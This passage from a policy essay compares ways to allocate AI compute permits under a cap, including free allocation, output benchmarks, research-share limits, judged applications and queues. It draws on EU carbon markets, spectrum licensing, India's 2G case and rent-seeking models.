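A lab that bought chips legally can fairly complain if a new cap leaves many of them idle. If it owns 100,000 chips that cost $31,000 each and the cap idles 40,000 of them, it loses at most $1.24 billion. Suppose also that a chip-hour costs $2 to supply and the cap raises its price from $2 to $5. If the lab receives free permits for its other 60,000 chips and runs them all year, it earns an extra $3 on each of about 526 million chip-hours, or $1.58 billion, which is more than it lost on the idle chips.

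One year of free permits would therefore more than compensate the lab for its idle hardware. Chips also become obsolete within a few years, so compensating labs for past investment justifies a short programme of free permits at most. The authority could give away some permits for two or three years and auction the rest.

Free permits can also win over firms that might otherwise block a cap. The EU tried and failed to introduce a carbon tax in the 1990s, but its carbon market passed with nearly all allowances free. Nobody can know whether fewer free allowances would have been enough. But the current dispute shows that firms may demand free allowances again each time they are about to be phased out.

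The EU now justifies free allocation mainly as a way to keep production from moving abroad. If European steelmakers pay for carbon and foreign competitors don't, production may relocate, and Europe would lose jobs without reducing global emissions. The European Parliament's research service notes that the import charge doesn't yet cover every industry exposed to this risk (EPRS 2026).

Martin, Muûls and colleagues (2014), in *Industry Compensation under Relocation Risk*, tested whether free allowances went to the firms most likely to relocate. They interviewed managers at 761 manufacturing firms in six European countries and asked how carbon pricing would affect plans to close or move production. They combined the answers with data on jobs and emissions, then calculated where each free allowance would best prevent relocation. The EU's rules substantially overcompensated firms for the risk.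 A better division of the same number of allowances would have cut the expected job losses by more than half.

Managers might have exaggerated their plans to leave in the hope of getting free allowances. If so, the real risk was smaller and the overcompensation larger. In a companion article, Martin and colleagues found that firms with high emissions relative to the value they produced were more likely to leave, but firms in industries with a lot of foreign trade generally weren't. Yet EU rules at the time let an industry qualify on trade alone if its trade exceeded 30 percent by the EU's measure. Since 2021 the EU has multiplied trade by emissions intensity, so an industry needs a substantial amount of both.

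Free allowances prevent relocation only if a firm loses them when it leaves. Otherwise it can sell them and move. The EU therefore has to link allowances to continued production, which reintroduces the distortions that a fixed allocation would avoid.

Bornstein and Bedi expect "AI leakage", meaning that companies would move computing abroad, if companies have to buy allowances, but they don't estimate how much. Existing data centres are hard to move, but AI companies are building so many new ones that they could build the next ones in another country. An international cap or control over chip deliveries would leave them fewer places to go. No government has similar control over the raw materials for steel or cement. The case for free allowances is therefore strongest when one country imposes a cap alone.

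### How the rules favour existing firms

The choice of baseline years can shift billions of dollars between firms. In the running example, suppose that two years earlier the incumbent held 30 units, the conglomerate held 60 and the entrant did not exist. If that year were the baseline, the incumbent would receive 40 permits instead of 54, the conglomerate 80 instead of 54, and the entrant none instead of 12. At $60 million a permit, the conglomerate would gain $1.56 billion a year, while the incumbent would lose $840 million and the entrant $720 million.

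If the baseline date is in the future, firms have a reason to add hardware before it. An incumbent that adds 10 units before the authority counts receives 57 permits instead of 54, worth nearly $190 million more each year. Its rivals have the same incentive, and if all firms expand by the same proportion, their shares stay the same but many of the chips they bought sit idle under the cap. A government that feared rapid AI progress would have encouraged a hardware buildup just before the cap. Using a past date avoids this, although labs that already expect a cap may be expanding partly to improve their claims.

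Basing allocation on past output also creates a problem when firms shrink. For 2013 to 2020, the EU based industrial plants' free allowances on their typical output from 2005 to 2008 or from 2009 to 2010, whichever was higher. Many plants had cut production after the 2008 financial crisis and could still claim allowances for goods they no longer made. The EU tried to limit this by halving a plant's allocation if its output fell below half the baseline, but a plant just below that threshold could then double its allocation by producing slightly more.

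Branger, Ponssard and colleagues (2015), in *EU ETS, Free Allocations, and Activity Level Thresholds*, studied 246 plants that make clinker, the main ingredient of cement, and estimated that the thresholds led to 5.8 million tonnes of excess production in 2012, about 5 percent of EU output. Since 2021 the EU has adjusted allocations when output rises or falls by at least 15 percent, so a plant near a threshold has less to gain from a small change.

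An AI lab could game such a threshold more cheaply. Running an H100 for an hour costs about ten cents in electricity, so the lab could protect a future permit worth $3 by running pointless work on an idle chip.

Regular updating also weakens the effect of the carbon price. If the gas plant receives 0.3 free allowances next year for each megawatt-hour it generates this year, its net carbon cost is about €8 instead of €32, and it can sell electricity for €68 instead of €92. The lower price shrinks the windfall but gives customers less reason to save electricity.

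Firms founded after the baseline have to buy the permits that established rivals receive free. In a frictionless market they would still buy as much compute as they could use profitably, but their rivals would start each year with billions of dollars more. Governments often reserve permits for newcomers. The EU reserved 5 percent of its cap for 2013 to 2020, and its reserve for 2021 to 2030 began with 331 million allowances.

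A 5 percent reserve would hold six of the 120 permits in the running example, but the entrant could profitably use 20. Existing firms might take some of the six, because the EU also uses its reserve for established plants that expand. That may be enough in cement, where companies seldom build new plants, but AI grows so much faster that a newcomer could need a large share of the market within two years.

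The rules for the reserve can also reward the wrong investments. Germany's early rules gave a new coal plant about twice as many free allowances per unit of electricity as a new gas plant. If a compute authority gave permits for every chip an entrant ordered, it would favour a firm that ordered more chips over one that could do the same work with fewer.

The EU stops giving a plant free allowances when it closes. Few voters would support subsidizing a closed factory, and the rule discourages companies from moving abroad. But a plant that loses €10 million a year on its products will stay open if it receives allowances worth €15 million. In AI, a declining lab might go on running outdated models to keep its free permits, leaving fewer for newcomers to buy.

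### Allowances in proportion to AI use

Bornstein and Bedi apply the benchmarking formula to inference. They reject equal shares because OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and would have to turn many away if it received the same amount as a small company such as Harvey AI. In their version, O is the number of operations a company performs and B is the power an efficient company needs per operation.

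A company that performs 10²⁷ operations a year, roughly their estimate for OpenAI's inference, would receive 100 times as many allowances as one that performs 10²⁵, if both have the same assistance factor. This is close to grandfathering, with an adjustment for how much power the chips use.

The formula also counts computation as output, although customers want answers. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that an average query takes about 8×10¹⁴ operations. If a company learns to answer it with half as many, its measured output halves, and its allocation eventually halves too. Bornstein and Bedi praise the Chinese lab DeepSeek for efficiency gains of this kind, yet under their formula these gains would bring no lasting surplus of allowances to sell. An authority could count answers instead, but companies might then raise their totals with short answers that need little computation.

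Small, efficient companies may also have few spare allowances to sell. With an assistance factor of 1, a company's surplus is O × (B − E), where E is the power it uses per operation. If both companies in the example beat the benchmark by 10 percent, the large one has 100 times as many allowances to sell. Large companies can usually buy the newest and most efficient chips first, so small ones may have to buy allowances from them. The scheme would exempt companies below a minimum size, so they would avoid the cost but have nothing to sell.

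The formula also doesn't set a total, so it creates an efficiency standard with trading instead of a compute cap. If every assistance factor is 1, the number of allowances equals B multiplied by the companies' total operations, so it doubles when measured use doubles. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, which they think will reduce computation. But if chips need 30 percent less power per operation while use quadruples, the authority would issue 2.8 times as many allowances, and each would cover more operations than before.

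A correction factor would restore the cap, but companies could then gain permits at one another's expense by using more compute. If the incumbent raised its share of all operations from 45 to 50 percent, it would receive 60 of the 120 permits instead of 54, and its rivals would lose six. The authority could lower the assistance factor for large companies, and Bornstein and Bedi suggest doing so in response to monopolistic behaviour. A lab's compute allocation would then depend partly on an official's opinion of its conduct.

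### A fixed percentage for research

Some proposals from 2026 would limit the share of compute a company may use to improve AI. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that leading companies use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research whose results they publish. That would leave 5 percent for making models more capable. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, uses a 10 percent limit as an example.

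Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, consider a limit of 15 percent from January 2027. They roughly estimate that it would add a year before an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly accelerate AI research. They think a year is probably too short to prevent disaster, and want governments to use the time to put a stronger policy such as Plan A in place.

A percentage limit divides research compute in proportion to the chips companies already have, even though the same percentage applies to all of them. Under a 15% limit, a company with total compute H may use 0.15 × H for research. This is the grandfathering formula with current holdings in place of past ones. A company with a million chips may use 150,000 for research, while one with 100,000 may use 15,000.

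The limit could also widen the gap in research compute between the large company and the smaller one. The web edition of Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) gives an example in which a company under no restrictions uses 66 percent of its compute to improve capabilities. Suppose the large company starts at that share, while the smaller one has few customers and uses all its compute for research. The large company then has 6.6 times as much research compute as the smaller one before the limit and ten times as much afterwards.

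Grandfathering with resale would let the smaller company buy permits if it had better research ideas. Under a 15 percent limit on research, it has to acquire 100 chips to gain 15 for research, and either find customers or another permitted use for the other 85 or leave them idle. This is easiest for a company that already has a popular product. Under the AI Futures Project's 70 percent minimum, a lab without a product would have to start serving customers before it could do much research.

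The limit rises with a company's holdings, so it doesn't cap total research compute. If a company's compute quadruples each year, its research compute returns to its original level about 13 months after a cut in the research share from 66 to 15 percent.

The AI Futures Project argues that a compute limit would apply to all frontier companies equally, so a government could not use it to punish a company it disliked. This is an advantage over case-by-case decisions. But the same percentage affects companies of different sizes very differently, and the proposal doesn't specify how large a company must be to count as frontier. Dean and Larsen include an appendix on restricting the rules to frontier companies, which would exempt smaller ones.

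An exemption based on size can also discourage a company from growing. Suppose the limit applies only to companies with at least 50,000 chips. A company with 49,000 can use them all for research, which is more than a company with 300,000 may use. If it grows to 50,000, it may use only 7,500 for research. It would need about 327,000 chips to do as much research as before.

Exempting every company's first 50,000 chips would avoid the sudden drop. If companies could also use 15 percent of their remaining chips for research, the company with a million chips could use 192,500 and the one with 100,000 could use 57,500. The larger company would have ten times as many chips but only about 3.3 times as much research compute. Large companies would therefore have a reason to divide their chips among nominally separate firms, much as DISH bid through two small ones.

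Companies could also try to avoid the limit by relabeling research as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies change or redescribe their activities for this reason. In doubtful cases, they would rather count too much as capabilities research than too little.

Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job and outside auditors check the records. They argue that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company with a million chips could hide 60,000 of them. That is four times the 15,000 chips that a rival with 100,000 could use for research under the 15 percent limit.

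## Administrative assignment: judged applications, queues and official discretion

Grandfathering and benchmarking allocate permits based only on what a firm has used or produced. Officials who choose the recipients themselves can also look at a firm's plans. In a judged application, known in the telecoms industry as a beauty contest, they compare those plans against stated criteria. In a queue, they serve applicants in order until the permits run out. With open discretion, a minister or agency decides without committing to any criteria or order.

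Judged applications, queues and official discretion all differ from safety licensing. A safety licence depends on whether an applicant is fit to run large amounts of compute, and any number of labs can qualify. If ten labs qualify and the cap leaves room for four, officials still have to choose among them or let them bid. A government could use the safety test to ration compute by raising the standard until only four labs pass, and the rejected labs would find it hard to prove that it had done so.

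### From criteria to enforcement

In a judged application, the authority announces how many permits it has and what it wants in return, such as safety research or cheap access for universities. Applicants submit plans by a deadline. Officials reject plans that fail the minimum requirements, score the rest and pick those with the highest totals. The winners' promises become conditions of their permits, and the authority has to check that the winners keep them.

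Officials use judgement at every step, including steps that look mechanical. Suppose the incumbent lab scores 9 out of 10 for its safety plan and 5 for public benefit, while the entrant scores 6 and 9. If safety counts for 60 percent of the total, the incumbent wins 7.4 to 7.2. If the criteria count equally, the entrant wins 7.5 to 7. An official who has read the applications before setting the weights can therefore choose the winner without changing any scores. Publishing the weights in advance prevents this, but officials still have to use judgement to score each application.

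### What money bids leave out

The best argument for judged applications is that profit is a poor guide to what compute is worth to the public. In the running example, suppose the entrant works on vaccines and each of its permits brings the public $30 million in benefits that the entrant can't charge for. The best division is then 50 permits for the incumbent, 30 for the conglomerate and 40 for the entrant, which is worth $300 million a year more than the 60, 40 and 20 that an auction produces. If the officials are wrong and the public benefit doesn't exist, the same division wastes $300 million. They therefore need to be right more than half the time to do better than the auction.

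Officials could get the same division by holding an auction and subsidising the entrant by $30 million per permit. But they would need the same judgement to set the subsidy, and the entrant would still need $1.6 billion of its own. Officials who judge applications can award permits free or for a share of later revenue, so a good lab without rich backers can win. They can also decide that the industry needs a fourth independent developer and choose the most promising one, which a holding limit can't do.

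### American hearings

The United States tried judged applications for decades. After a Supreme Court decision in 1945, the FCC had to hear competing applicants for a radio or television licence before granting it to one of them. Its criteria included diverse ownership of the media and whether the owners would run the station themselves. In 1993 a federal appeals court struck down the preference for owner-managers as arbitrary, because after 28 years the FCC had no evidence that they ran better stations. Winners could also stop running their stations themselves after a year.

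The hearings didn't prevent favouritism. In 1957 the FCC gave Miami's Channel 10 to a subsidiary of National Airlines, although the FCC's hearing examiner had recommended another applicant. A congressional investigation found that Richard Mack, a commissioner who voted for the airline, had taken money from a lawyer who was helping it. Mack resigned in 1958, and the FCC later took the licence away from the subsidiary. Because the examiner's recommendation was published, outsiders could see that the commissioners had overruled it.

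In the early 1980s the FCC used hearings to award mobile-phone licences in the 30 largest markets and received nearly 200 applications, many of them more than a thousand pages long. The applicants were mostly competent and proposed similar networks, so officials had to compare small differences in coverage maps. The FCC soon switched to lotteries for the remaining markets. It told Congress in 1997 that the average time from application to licence had been 720 days with hearings, 412 with lotteries and 233 with auctions.

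The four firms in the running example earn $9.94 billion a year from their permits, so such a delay would cost about $830 million for each month that officials left all the permits unassigned. That is more than the $300 million gained in a year by judging the entrant correctly. The authority could let firms keep their old compute while it decided, but incumbents would then profit from dragging out the process.

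### Sweden's 3G contest

While Britain and Germany auctioned their 3G licences in 2000, Sweden awarded its licences through a contest. Ten companies applied for four licences, which cost little more than a 100,000-kronor application fee. The regulator first checked each applicant's finances and technical plans, then ranked the applicants that passed according to how much of the country they promised to cover and how soon.

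Telia, the former monopoly and Sweden's largest mobile operator, failed the first stage because the regulator considered its technical plan inadequate. The state still owned about 70 percent of Telia, so the result is good evidence that officials can judge a contest without favouring an incumbent, even one mostly owned by their own government. Telia's rejection affected the market less than it might have, because in 2001 the company agreed to build a shared 3G network with Tele2, one of the winners.

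The winners promised to cover 8.86 million people, nearly the whole population, by the end of 2003, but none of them met the deadline. Orange gave up in 2002 without launching a service, and the others blamed late equipment and slow planning permission for masts. The regulator refused to relax the deadline before it passed, but afterwards it gave the remaining operators more time instead of cancelling their licences. Cancelling them would have left customers with fewer networks, and the operators knew this.

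Applicants judged on their promises may never have to keep them, whereas auction winners have to pay what they bid. A careless applicant can therefore beat a realistic one by promising more. Auctions can include obligations too, but the authority sets the same ones for every bidder. Britain required the winners of its 3G auction to cover 80 percent of the population by the end of 2007, and when O2 fell short, Ofcom threatened to cut four months from its licence. A compute authority could use a similar penalty by releasing permits quarterly and withholding the next batch from a lab that had not done the safety research it promised.

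Officials who don't hold an auction also have to guess a price. France asked for €4.95 billion for each of its four 3G licences in 2001 and attracted only two applicants. It then cut the price to €619 million plus a share of revenue.

### Prices and service after auctions and contests

A 2011 article by Myunghwan Park, Sang-Woo Lee and Yong-Jae Choi, *Does Spectrum Auctioning Harm Consumers?*, compared 3G markets in richer countries and found no evidence that customers fared worse after auctions than after judged contests. Phone companies often argue that auctions do harm customers, because winners recover the cost through higher prices or build their networks more slowly. The finding fits economic theory, since a company that has already paid for a licence can't get the money back by charging more than its customers will pay.

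The comparison has a weakness because governments did not choose their methods at random. Sweden and Finland held contests and already had some of the world's most advanced mobile markets, so good service there may be weak evidence of the contests' effects. The finding therefore weakens the argument against auctions but does not show that contests do harm.

Thomas Hazlett and Roberto Muñoz compared 28 national mobile markets in 2009 and found that prices fell when governments released more spectrum. The amount of spectrum may have mattered more to customers than how governments assigned it. A compute cap fixes the amount, so customers would depend more on whether the permits went to firms that compete with each other.

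### India's queue

India's experience in 2008 suggests that a queue leaves officials no less room for favouritism than a contest. At the time, a company needed a licence to run a mobile network, and the licence also gave it access to a starting amount of spectrum. A full set of regional licences cost 16.6 billion rupees, about $420 million. The government had taken this price from a 2001 auction, when India had 3 phones per 100 people. By 2008 it had 26, according to The Hindu.

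The telecoms ministry handled applications in the order they arrived. By 24 September 2007 it had 167, and that day it announced that it would accept no more after 1 October. Over 300 more arrived in the following week. On 2 November the minister, A. Raja, decided to consider only those received by 25 September, but he didn't make this public for more than two months. The Supreme Court noted in its judgment, reproduced on the legal database Indian Kanoon, that the earlier date helped property companies with no telecoms experience that had applied on 24 September.

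Other parts of the government had objected. The law minister wanted a group of ministers to consider the matter, and the finance ministry's top official asked how a 2001 price could apply in 2007. The prime minister wrote to Raja to urge fairness and transparency, and suggested an auction where feasible. Raja replied within hours that an auction would be unfair to new companies, because the existing ones had received their spectrum without a separate charge.

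On 7 January 2008 Raja also changed the first-come, first-served rule so that a company's place depended on when it paid the fee and supplied bank guarantees, instead of when it had applied. Three days later the ministry announced the new rule and gave applicants less than an hour to collect their offers from its headquarters. Companies normally had 15 days to meet the conditions, but some arrived with bank drafts already prepared. The ministry received the completed paperwork for 78 licences the same day.

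Company representatives raced to the reception desk, and Frontline's *Questionable acquittals* (2018) describes their physical fitness as the main deciding factor. Swan Telecom came first in Delhi, where there was enough spectrum for only one new licensee. Some companies that had applied in 2004 or 2006 ended up behind others that applied in August or September 2007.

In February 2012 the Supreme Court of India cancelled all 122 licences and ordered an auction. It held that a queue involves "an element of pure chance or accident" and favours anyone with a contact in government, who can learn early that a public asset is available and apply before better-qualified rivals. The court called a fair and well-publicised auction perhaps the best way to allocate such assets. In an opinion later that year, it declined to rank auctions against other methods in general, but said it would strike down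 any method that was patently unfair (Supreme Court of India, 2012).

The same problem could easily arise with compute. Suppose the authority sells the 120 permits in the running example for $10 million each, first come, first served, and the politically connected applicant learns the opening time a day early. Without resale, it would buy 30 permits, since its thirtieth is worth $10 million to it. With resale at $60 million each, it would ask for all 120 and make $6 billion. Accepting applications for a month and treating them as simultaneous would remove the advantage of arriving early, but officials would then need another way to choose among applicants.

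### What the state lost

India's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), found in its *Performance Audit Report on the Issue of Licences and Allocation of 2G* (2010) that 85 of the 122 licences had gone to companies that did not meet the eligibility rules and had concealed facts or submitted fictitious documents. It also used four indicators of the market price to estimate how much more the state could have charged.

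| Basis of the estimate | Loss on 122 new licences (billion rupees) | Loss including other spectrum awards (billion rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of shares in Swan | 332 | 577 |
| Offer from S Tel, an applicant | 390 | 674 |
| Sale of shares in Unitech's phone business | 404 | 696 |
| Prices in the 2010 auction of 3G spectrum | 1,025 | 1,766 |

The highest figure, nearly $40 billion at the time, became famous, but 42 percent of it concerns spectrum that went to existing operators, not the new licences. It also assumes that companies in 2008 would have paid 2010 prices for a different generation of spectrum. The ministry objected to that comparison and to the use of S Tel's offer, which was conditional and which the company later withdrew. CAG replied that S Tel withdrew it only in 2010, after its rivals had obtained licences and the market had changed.

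The estimates from share sales have a different flaw. The Norwegian company Telenor paid 61.2 billion rupees for 67.25 percent of Unitech's phone business, which implies a total value of 91 billion. But Telenor bought newly issued shares, so the 91 billion included the cash it had put in. Without that cash, the business was worth about 30 billion rupees, less than twice the licence fee. The state probably did undercharge, but by much less than these estimates imply.

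Later auctions didn't settle the argument. The first sale of the cancelled spectrum, in November 2012, raised only about 94 billion rupees and drew no bids for Delhi or Mumbai. Phone companies complained that the government was holding back spectrum and had set the minimum prices too high, according to Vantage Asia's *2G spectrum auctions*. A larger sale in 2014, which included more valuable frequencies, raised about 612 billion rupees. Prosecutors had put the loss on the 122 licences at just over 220 billion rupees. CAG itself called its figures "presumptive", since only an auction in 2008 could have revealed the price.

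Lost revenue is also different from economic waste. Raja defended the policy as a way to increase competition and lower call prices, and if the low fee had brought in efficient new networks, customers might have gained some of what the state lost. The stronger evidence of waste is that six new companies received spectrum in 81 service areas, but by the end of 2009 none had launched the services its licences required, and existing operators that needed the spectrum couldn't use it.

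### The acquittals and the appeal

Raja and 16 other defendants stood trial for conspiracy and corruption. Prosecutors alleged that Raja had arranged the queue to favour Swan and Unitech, and that people behind Swan had routed 2 billion rupees to a television company as a reward. On 21 December 2017 Judge O. P. Saini acquitted all the defendants, concluding that "some people created a scam by artfully arranging a few selected facts".

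Judge Saini accepted that officials had proposed an early cut-off because so many applications were arriving, and that handling 575 of them one at a time had become impractical. He found no evidence that Raja had set the date as part of a conspiracy, and noted that no rule prevented the winners from selling shares. Frontline objects that Saini never adequately explained why Raja moved the date to 25 September, and that he relied on one official's testimony where it helped Raja after rejecting it elsewhere.

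The two courts could both be right. The Supreme Court ruled the award arbitrary, while Saini had to decide whether prosecutors had proved a crime, and the Supreme Court had told him not to rely on its findings. A compute authority could similarly make an indefensible allocation without anyone being able to prove corruption. Criminal law is therefore a weak safeguard against favouritism, and applicants would need the right to challenge the allocation itself.

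The Delhi High Court agreed in March 2024 to hear the prosecutors' appeal against the acquittals, finding that they had an arguable case, according to ThePrint's *Delhi HC admits CBI's appeal challenging acquittal of A Raja, others*. Prosecutors were still asking for hearing dates in February 2025, according to Rediff's *Appeal against 2G acquittals 'ripe for hearing', CBI tells HC* (2025). Another long dispute from the affair concerned a one-off fee that the government tried to charge operators, after the 2012 judgment, for spectrum above certain limits. The Bombay High Court struck down the fee in June 2026, Business Today's *Big win for Airtel, Voda as Bombay HC strikes down* (2026) reported.

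The companies held their licences for four years before cancellation. A lab that kept improperly assigned compute for that long could train several generations of models before it lost its permits, and a court could not easily undo that advantage. Objections would have to be settled quickly, perhaps in a few weeks allowed for appeals before any permits took effect.

### Satellite spectrum without an auction

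India is again planning to assign spectrum without an auction, this time for satellite internet. Three companies have licences: Elon Musk's Starlink, Eutelsat OneWeb (backed by the Indian conglomerate Bharti) and the satellite arm of Reliance Jio, India's largest phone company. A 2023 law allows officials to assign their frequencies, as Outlook Business' *DoT drops draft spectrum rules* explains.

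The government argues that satellite companies can share spectrum. SIA-India (2023), an industry association, told the regulator that many satellite networks can reuse the same frequencies in the same place, so exclusive rights would waste them. The communications minister, Jyotiraditya Scindia, has made the same argument and said that every licensed company will get spectrum, according to TelecomTalk's *Satellite Spectrum in India Won't be Allocated like 2G Airwaves*. If so, officials don't have to choose among fit applicants as they did in 2008. The case therefore offers little support for assigning compute administratively, since two labs can't use the same permit at the same time.

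The companies' positions largely follow their interests. Starlink, Amazon's Kuiper and Bharti supported administrative assignment, while Jio wanted an auction, according to Outlook Business' *Govt backs administrative allocation of satellite spectrum amid telcos push for auctions*. Jio's owner, Reliance, could easily afford to bid, and an auction would have raised costs for satellite companies that may compete with Jio's phone network. Outlook Business' *TRAI Releases Service Conditions for Satcoms, Proposes 4% AGR Spectrum Charge* reports that both Jio and Airtel, Bharti's phone company, have also complained that cheap satellite spectrum could give Starlink an unfair advantage.

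Without an auction, the companies have had to argue over the price. In May 2025 the regulator recommended an annual charge of 4 percent of revenue, plus 500 rupees for each urban customer. Starlink and Kuiper had asked for less than 1 percent, and the telecoms ministry favoured 5 percent. A government commission approved most of the regulator's terms on 3 September 2026, according to The Pioneer's *DCC approves TRAI's satcom spectrum recommendations* (2026). Kumar (2026) reported in *Satcom spectrum pricing clears key hurdle, commercial services closer* that the proposal then had to go through a committee of several ministries and the Cabinet.

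Draft rules for assigning spectrum without auctions appeared in June, but they leave out low-orbit satellite broadband, the service Starlink sells. The law firm Khaitan & Co (2026) thinks the ministry may intend to deal with it separately. The companies also need a second security clearance before they can launch. Musk has alleged that business interests are holding Starlink back, but nobody has published evidence for this. The government says all three companies are at about the same stage, according to Prokerala's *Satcom players at same regulatory stage in India, spectrum pricing decision close* (2026). The Hindi-language newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reported that the spectrum price and the security conditions were still undecided in early November.

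Musk's complaint is hard to test because security reviews happen mostly in private and a slow review looks much like a deliberate delay. Under a compute cap, officials could likewise favour a lab's rivals by clearing them first, even if every lab had bought its permits at auction. A deadline for each review, with written reasons for any extension, would make such favouritism harder.

### Secret criteria for access to AI models

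The United States already gives officials a say in who may use some of the most capable AI models. Anthropic had offered its Mythos cybersecurity model to selected partners through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the partner lists now required government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating who got access.

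The government had not published its framework by mid-October. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that it was therefore unclear which models the framework covered, who could see it and whether companies could share models with other governments. A company that officials leave off a partner list can't tell whether it failed a security test or lacked the right contacts. In India, judges could compare Raja's decisions with a published deadline and the ministry's own files, but an American company challenging a refusal would have much less to compare it with.

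Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing detailed criteria for a model that can find software flaws might show attackers which systems the government is worried about. There is also no public evidence that officials have used the framework to reward friends. But the secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect, and it makes a false accusation hard for an honest official to disprove.

The framework governs access to models, not compute, and officials can approve another company without removing one. Under a compute cap they would have to remove one, which would give rejected labs more reason to suspect favouritism and well-connected labs more reason to seek it. A compute authority could keep its security checks confidential and still publish its other criteria, their weights, each applicant's score and the reasons for it.

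## How political influence enters each method

Firms can lobby the officials who assign compute, but they can also lobby the officials who write the rules for auctions and grandfathering. Critics often claim that administrative assignment favours well-connected firms and that markets don't. Testing that claim requires examining every point in each method where an official's choice can make a firm richer.

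### A contest for 20 permits

Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that monopolies and tariffs cost society more than economists had thought, because firms also spend money to obtain them. Anne Krueger named this rent-seeking in 1974, in an article about import licences. Firms competing for a valuable licence may together spend up to its full value on lobbyists, lawyers and favours, and none of that spending produces anything.

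Suppose officials will give 20 permits to one of several applicants, and permits trade at $60 million each. The prize is worth $1.2 billion to any winner, whether it uses the permits or sells them. Assume that an applicant's chance of winning equals its share of all lobbying spending, and that losers don't get their money back. An applicant that spends x while its rivals spend Y in total then expects a profit, in millions of dollars, of

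1,200 × x/(x + Y) − x.

It keeps spending until another dollar would add only a dollar to its expected winnings. If there are n identical applicants, each stops at

x = 1,200 × (n − 1)/n².

Two applicants spend $300 million each, which together is half the $1.2 billion prize. Four spend $225 million each, or $900 million in total, and total spending approaches $1.2 billion as more applicants join.

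Political connections affect who wins. If each dollar the connected applicant spends sways officials as much as three dollars spent by its only rival, they each spend $225 million and the connected applicant has a 75% chance of winning. Its expected profit is $675 million, compared with $75 million for its rival.

Resale moves compute to firms that can use it better, but it also makes an official's favour worth more to firms that can't use the permits well. Without resale, 20 permits are worth $590 million to the connected applicant and $1,390 million to an entrant with no other permits. If each dollar spent on influence is equally effective for both, the connected applicant spends $123 million, the entrant spends $291 million, and the entrant wins 70 percent of the time. With resale, they are equally likely to win, and their combined spending rises from $414 million to $600 million. Hanley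 and MacKenzie (2010), in *The Effects of Rent Seeking*, cite two earlier models in which allowing resale also tends to increase such spending.

Lobbying isn't always harmful in these models. *Permit Markets with Political and Market Distortions* (Dickson and MacKenzie, 2022) analyses a market in which a few dominant firms both lobby for permits and influence their price. If the regulator responds only weakly, lobbying can improve how permits are distributed.

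Actual spending on lobbying rarely comes close to the sums in the example. In a paper for the World Bank's *First International Conference on Carbon Pricing* (2019), Burghaus, Koch and colleagues collected the spending that lobby groups for eight industries in the carbon market had declared in the EU's lobbying register. The total is about €101 million, which covers lobbying on all EU laws that interested these groups. Free carbon allowances have been worth nearly €20 billion a year on average since 2013.

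The simple model leaves out several reasons for this gap. Official criteria settle much of the outcome, so lobbyists compete over only part of the prize. A company that lobbies for its whole industry pays the cost itself but shares the benefit with competitors. Bribery is a crime, and many countries limit donations. Some spending, such as managers' time or a well-paid job for a former official, never appears in a register. Low spending may also simply mean that influence is cheap, which wastes less money but is no fairer to the firms that lose.

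### Lobbying for carbon allowances

The economist Ashwin Rode measured political influence on Britain's first allocation of carbon allowances. In January 2004 the government published a provisional plan that relied on officials' projections of emissions. Firms could appeal, and the final plan gave many of them different amounts. Rode compared the two plans for 247 firms and searched Parliament's register of interests for MPs with financial ties to each firm, such as shares, directorships or gifts, including a day at Wimbledon as BP's guest.

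Forty-seven firms had ties to at least one MP. Among firms with similar provisional allocations, finances and industries, those with ties to more MPs received more allowances in the final plan. Rode illustrates the estimates with a 3.2 percent increase, which for the average firm meant 27,640 more allowances, worth about €276,000 at the price people then expected. In the running example, 3.2 percent of the incumbent lab's 54 grandfathered permits would be worth about $104 million a year.

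But connected firms don't seem to have won their appeals more often. By Rode's counts, 30 of the 47 connected firms and 130 of the roughly 200 others ended up with more than the provisional plan had offered. The connected firms' advantage must therefore lie in the size of their increases. The study can't rule out that they were also better at preparing a legitimate appeal.

Rode estimates that the lobbying wasted more than €100 million, but this figure comes from a contest model like the one above. Nobody recorded what firms spent or how many of them lobbied. An earlier version of the study put the loss at €137 million or more.

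Melnick (2024), in *Domestic Politics in the European Union's Emissions Trading System*, looked for a different kind of favouritism in Britain, towards places that mattered in elections. Plants received 2.6 percent more free allowances for each percentage point by which their constituency was more marginal, and plants in seats held by the governing party received 16.8 percent more than others. Neither difference was statistically significant, but 16.8 percent would be a large favour if real, so the study leaves the question open.

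*Public Interest vs. Interest Groups* (Anger, Böhringer and Oberndorfer, 2008) compared the allowances of 175 firms in Germany with the number of people their industry associations employed, which ranged from 7 to 350. A bigger association made no detectable difference by itself, but in one of two estimates, heavy emitters with a large association received more allowances. Because emissions data from before 2005 were unavailable, that estimate used firms' past employment to predict their emissions. It is reliable only if past employment did not affect the allocation in some other way, for example because officials wanted to protect big employers.

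Burghaus and colleagues studied 5,652 firms in 29 European countries and found that, in manufacturing, 10 percent more lobbying spending by an industry was associated with about 1.3 percent more free allowances relative to emissions. They warn against reading this as cause and effect. Their lobbying figures come from 2018, long after the allocations they studied, so generous allowances might have helped pay for the lobbying. They also compared each firm only with itself and used one fixed lobbying figure for each industry, so the result seems to depend on firms with plants in more than one industry.

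Their model explains the link even if officials are honest. Officials want to give free allowances to firms that would otherwise move abroad, but only the firms know how costly a move would be. If every firm exaggerated the danger, officials would ignore them all. In the model, firms that are unlikely to leave therefore exaggerate only some of the time, and officials end up giving some of them too much. A compute authority would face the same problem if a lab threatened to build its next data centre in another country.

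Melnick cites a 2023 study by Bayer that fits this account. It found that governments gave more free allowances to firms headquartered abroad, whose threats to leave were more believable. A foreign-owned plant may therefore get a generous allocation even if its owners know nobody in government.

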